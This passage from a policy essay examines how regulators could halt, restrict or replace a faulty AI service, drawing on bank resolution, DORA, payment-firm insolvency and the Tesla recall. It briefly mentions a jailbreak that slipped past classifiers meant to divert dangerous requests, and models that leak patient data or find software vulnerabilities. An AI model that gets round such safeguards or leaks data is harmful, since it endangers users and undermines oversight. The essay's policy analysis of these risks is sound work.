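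The official in the hospital example has fifty-eight hours between Friday night and the first bookings on Monday, about as long as the Bank had. In *Responding to crises*, Smith (2026), who heads the Bank's work on resolution, writes that the Bank assumes it will have to act within a weekend. It can do so because it drew up its powers and plans in advance and prepares for the possible failure of individual firms several times a year. The official has no such plan and no list of buyers.

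The evidence that resolution works is still thin. The Bank has used a transfer only twice, for this subsidiary and for the Dunfermline Building Society in 2009, and has never used a bail-in. Both transfers worked, but both firms were small and had a willing buyer. Credit Suisse was far larger, with assets of about £506 billion. According to Cull, its authorities met frequently from October 2022 to prepare for its possible resolution. When it came close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss government arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead of resolving it, supported by 168 billion Swiss francs of emergency lending.

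### Payment firms that return the money late

Since 2021, failed payment firms in Britain have been able to enter a special administration designed for them. The court appoints an administrator whose objectives are to return customers' money, work promptly with regulators and payment systems, and either rescue the firm or wind it up. The administrator checks the firm's records against the money it holds, sets a deadline for claims, and asks the court to approve a plan for repaying customers.

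The *Independent Review of the Payment and Electronic Money Institution Insolvency Regulations 2021* (Plainer, 2025) lists twelve insolvency cases, the latest from November 2025. Customers often waited at least a year for the first payment. In several cases the administrators considered moving customers to another firm, as Ofgem does when an energy supplier fails, but this was often impracticable. The new firm would have had to check customers' identities under money-laundering rules, and some brokers lost the support of their banks. No large firm has yet gone through the procedure.

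The difference from Avro is largely due to records. Network companies know where every gas meter is, whichever supplier sends the bill. A payment firm's own records may be the only evidence of who owns what, and Plainer found that several failed firms had kept poor records.

Regulators try to fix this before a firm fails. The FCA expects payment firms to have a wind-down plan that identifies customers' money and explains how the firm would promptly return it, according to Linklaters' *FCA continues its focus on wind-down plans*. The FCA reviewed such plans and concluded they needed more work to be credible, according to Linklaters' *Catch up on our recent payments podcasts*. Since 7 May 2026, firms have also had to keep an up-to-date "resolution pack", according to The Payments Association's *UK e-money and payment institutions must comply with new safeguarding rules*. An administrator can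 use the documents in the pack to wind the firm down.

Even a perfect pack would mainly speed up refunds, but a shop that takes card payments through a failed firm also needs to take payments the next morning. Plainer would encourage administrators more strongly to rescue the business or transfer its customers where that serves the customers better. Plainer also wants more attention to arrangements that let merchants keep trading while they find a replacement.

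### Technology suppliers that banks rely on

A healthy bank can lose a critical service if one of its technology suppliers stops providing it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires each firm to keep a register of its technology contracts and write an exit plan for every service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must identify alternatives and show how the firm would move its data, and the firm must test it. The contract must require the supplier to continue the service during a transition period.

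DORA also sets up supervision of the most important suppliers. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate a supplier as critical based on how much disruption its failure would cause, how important its customers are and how hard it would be to replace. One of the three then becomes its lead overseer and can demand documents, carry out inspections and make recommendations.

The overseer cannot order the supplier to stop. Pressure comes through its customers:

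1. The overseer recommends a change, and the supplier has 60 days to agree or explain its refusal.
2. National supervisors tell the banks that use the supplier about the risks. If a bank does too little about them, its supervisor warns that an order may follow within 60 days.
3. As a last resort, the supervisor orders the bank to suspend its use of the service, wholly or in part, until the supplier has dealt with the risk. If necessary, it can make the bank end the contract.

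Before giving the order under DORA, the supervisor must consider whether it would endanger the bank's operations. It must also leave the bank enough time to carry out its exit plan. The emergency clause of the American AI Kill Switch Act contains neither requirement. But DORA's procedure can take months, so it is better suited to a supplier that neglects its security than to a model that is already leaking patients' details.

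The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, contained 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as firms such as Bloomberg and SAP, but no specialist AI developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock therefore has a designated supplier, while a bank that buys the same model directly from Anthropic does not. Either bank needs an exit plan if the model supports a critical function.

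Under Britain's critical third parties regime, whose rules took effect in January 2025, the Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators can then demand information and tests from the supplier itself and give it directions. If it breaks the rules, they can restrict or ban its services to financial firms. A ban would affect all the supplier's bank customers at once, whereas a DORA order applies to one bank at a time.

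A year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated anyone. The House of Commons Treasury Committee complained about this in January 2026 and wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated. Neither regime covers hospitals, so neither requires the hospital in the example to write an exit plan for its booking model.

### A recall that left the cars on the road

Carmakers can correct a faulty product while people keep using it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there. The US road safety regulator had concluded that Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane, did too little to make sure drivers paid attention.

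Tesla sent out new software over the internet, so no owner had to give up a car or visit a garage. The update made the warnings more prominent and added checks when a driver switched Autosteer on. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings could lose Autosteer for a time but could still drive. Tesla disagreed with the regulator's analysis but carried out the recall.

The update reached the cars quickly, but it may not have solved the problem. In April 2024 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate, citing 20 crashes involving cars that had received it. Owners had to opt in to part of the update and could reverse that part. A stricter regulator could have required Tesla to switch Autosteer off until tests showed that the new version worked. Owners would have lost little, because they could all steer the cars themselves.

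### Which of these methods suits an AI service

Ofgem and the Bank of England deal with companies that have failed while their service is still sound, and a regulator could do the same if an AI provider went bankrupt. Amazon already runs its own copies of Claude, so it could in principle take on Anthropic's direct customers if its right to use the model survived the bankruptcy. Moving customers doesn't help if the model is faulty, because a hospital that switched to Amazon's copy would still be using a faulty model. The Tesla recall is a better precedent in that case, because customers keep a version of the product without the dangerous part.

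The 20-day halt described earlier, which affected 1,000 customers, gives a rough idea of what each method would save:

| Measure | Customers' loss over 20 days | Where the faulty model still runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt at once | £33.5 million | Nowhere |
| Halt that exempts the ten largest customers | £13.5 million | At those ten |
| Halt with an older model that keeps 80 per cent of the value | £6.7 million | Nowhere |
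| 14 days' notice, then a halt until the repair is ready | £6 million | Everywhere for 14 days |
| Disabling one function worth 10 per cent of the value | £3.35 million | Everywhere, without that function |

These figures assume that customers look for replacements as quickly as they would in a full halt.

### Disabling one function

A provider can disable a function only if someone has traced the fault to it. If a hospital's model reveals other patients' details when it searches old messages, the provider can remove the model's access to those messages and let it keep booking scans. The AI Kill Switch Act's graduated measures include this kind of step.

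Claude Fable 5 was released with classifiers that, as Perez describes, sent requests touching on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, so someone writing a sermon would not have noticed the restriction. Such a filter works only if it recognises dangerous requests, and the June jailbreak showed that it can miss them. A regulator who cannot tell which function is at fault has to replace the whole model.

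### Returning to an older model

Switching customers to an older model that does 80 per cent of what they need would cut the loss in the example from £33.5 million to £6.7 million, or from about £1.7 million a day to about £335,000. A regulator could therefore justify the switch for a fault that did far less harm than one that would justify a shutdown.

The fallback could also make customers less inclined to look for something better. A small business that loses £200 a day instead of £1,000 may decide to wait. If all 1,000 customers kept the older model for the full 20 days, they would lose £11.2 million, which is still a third of the cost of a full halt.

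The speed of the switch to an older model matters more. If the provider needs two days to get the older model running, customers lose the full amount on those days, and their total loss rises from £6.7 million to about £10.5 million. Providers routinely retire old versions, so a regulator would have to require them to keep one ready.

**An older model may share the fault.** Models from one company often have similar training and safeguards. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable, so switching customers to Opus would have left that ability available to the public.

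A regulator can allow for this risk. Suppose the faulty model does £2 million of harm a day and the older one has a one in four chance of sharing the fault. Leaving the faulty model running for 20 days would do £40 million of harm, and a full halt would cost customers £33.5 million. Switching to the older model would cost £6.7 million in lost value and do £10 million of harm on average, so it remains the best choice. The regulator can reduce the uncertainty by testing the older model with the requests that set off the fault. But if the fault could lead to a catastrophe, even a small chance that the older model shares it may be too high.

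The older model has one practical advantage over a rival's because it can run on the computers that become free when the provider halts the faulty model.

### Notice and exemptions

Customers lose less when they have time to prepare. With 14 days' notice, the 990 small and medium-sized customers in the example could have replacements running before the halt began. Only the ten largest would lose money, £6 million over the last six days of the repair.

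**The danger continues during the notice period.** Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the model does each day:

- Below £1 million a day, the regulator does best to leave the model running until the provider has repaired it.
- Between £1 million and about £2 million a day, she does best to give 14 days' notice.
- Above about £2 million a day, she should halt it immediately.

Notice therefore helps only in the middle range, and only if the harm stays constant. Announcing that a model has an exploitable weakness may attract attackers who didn't know about it. Notice works much better for a model that gives slightly biased loan decisions than for one that helps people break into computers.

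An exemption lets a few customers keep using a service when the rest have to stop. Exempting the ten largest customers would be a poor choice if the model made dangerous mistakes, because those ten may also have the most patients or clients exposed to the mistakes. An exemption makes more sense when the danger is misuse by strangers. If a fault lets anonymous users obtain attack code, for example, a hospital that restricts the model to booking scans could keep using it, because the hospital isn't the source of the danger.

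A regulator who decides exemptions after announcing a halt will receive hundreds of applications, many from companies that only find the halt inconvenient. She could instead choose the exempt categories beforehand and require each exempt customer to say how it will control the risk and when it will stop using the service, much as the Pentagon did when it removed Claude. An exemption with no end date would give the largest customers no reason to prepare for the next halt.

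### Second suppliers

After the June order, the law firm Baker McKenzie advised companies to plan for models becoming unavailable and to consider building in several, though it warned that this could be costly and inefficient. A second supplier is worth more to some customers than to others.

Each of the 90 medium-sized customers loses £10,000 a day during a halt and needs 14 days to switch. Keeping a second model ready, so that it could switch in a day, would reduce its loss in a 20-day halt from £140,000 to £10,000. If there is a one in twenty chance of such a halt in any year, keeping the second model ready is worth up to £6,500 a year to each of these customers and up to £95,000 a year to each of the ten largest. The 900 small customers can already switch in a day and would gain nothing.

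Customers deciding how much to spend on a fallback will count only their own losses. A hospital would leave out the harm to patients who miss their scans, and would therefore spend too little. This is a good reason for a rule like DORA's, which makes banks write and test exit plans whether or not they think the expense is worthwhile. A similar rule for hospitals could be limited to services whose loss would harm patients.

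**Rivals may not have enough spare computing capacity.** Suppose the halted provider handled 40 per cent of all AI requests, and the rivals handling the other 60 per cent could each take on a tenth more work. They could absorb requests equal to 6 per cent of the market, which is 15 per cent of the halted provider's requests, and the other 85 per cent would have to wait. The energy supplier Bulb posed the same problem when it failed, and the government paid to keep it operating. For a very large AI provider, running an older model on the provider's own machines may be the only fallback big enough.

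**Everyone may move at once.** Even if rivals have enough computers, they may not be able to set up new accounts fast enough. When the energy supplier Avro failed, Ofgem moved its customers as a group, so nobody had to apply. AI customers could avoid some of the rush by opening an account with a second supplier in advance, and a regulator could ask rivals to serve hospitals and emergency services first. But if most customers chose the same second supplier, that supplier would become as hard to stop after a halt as the first had been, just as the energy rescues enlarged Octopus.

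### Practising the switch

Customers cannot be sure that a fallback works until they have tried it. DORA requires firms to test their exit plans, and the British kill switch amendment would have required data centres to hold regular emergency exercises. The FCA found that payment firms' wind-down plans were not credible, which shows what can happen when plans exist mainly on paper.

The hospital could run a simple drill on a quiet afternoon, with staff warned and the provider on the phone, by disconnecting the model for an hour and trying to book patients without it. For a customer that loses £10,000 when the service is down for an eight-hour working day, an hour's drill would cost about £1,250. A second drill could reconnect the model and check what the booking program does with the messages that have piled up.

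A one-hour drill is too short to reveal every problem. Staff who know the model will be back at three o'clock may put difficult cases aside until then, as the heavy users in the Korean study put off their own work. A hospital could run longer drills once short ones go well, and providers could occasionally switch all their customers to the older model for a few hours so that everyone learns what it cannot do.

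The first drill would still expose the hospital's worst problem, that its calendar accepts entries only from the booking program. The software company could change that during an ordinary week, but if the hospital discovered it on the Monday morning after a halt, patients would be waiting while somebody tried to reach the company.
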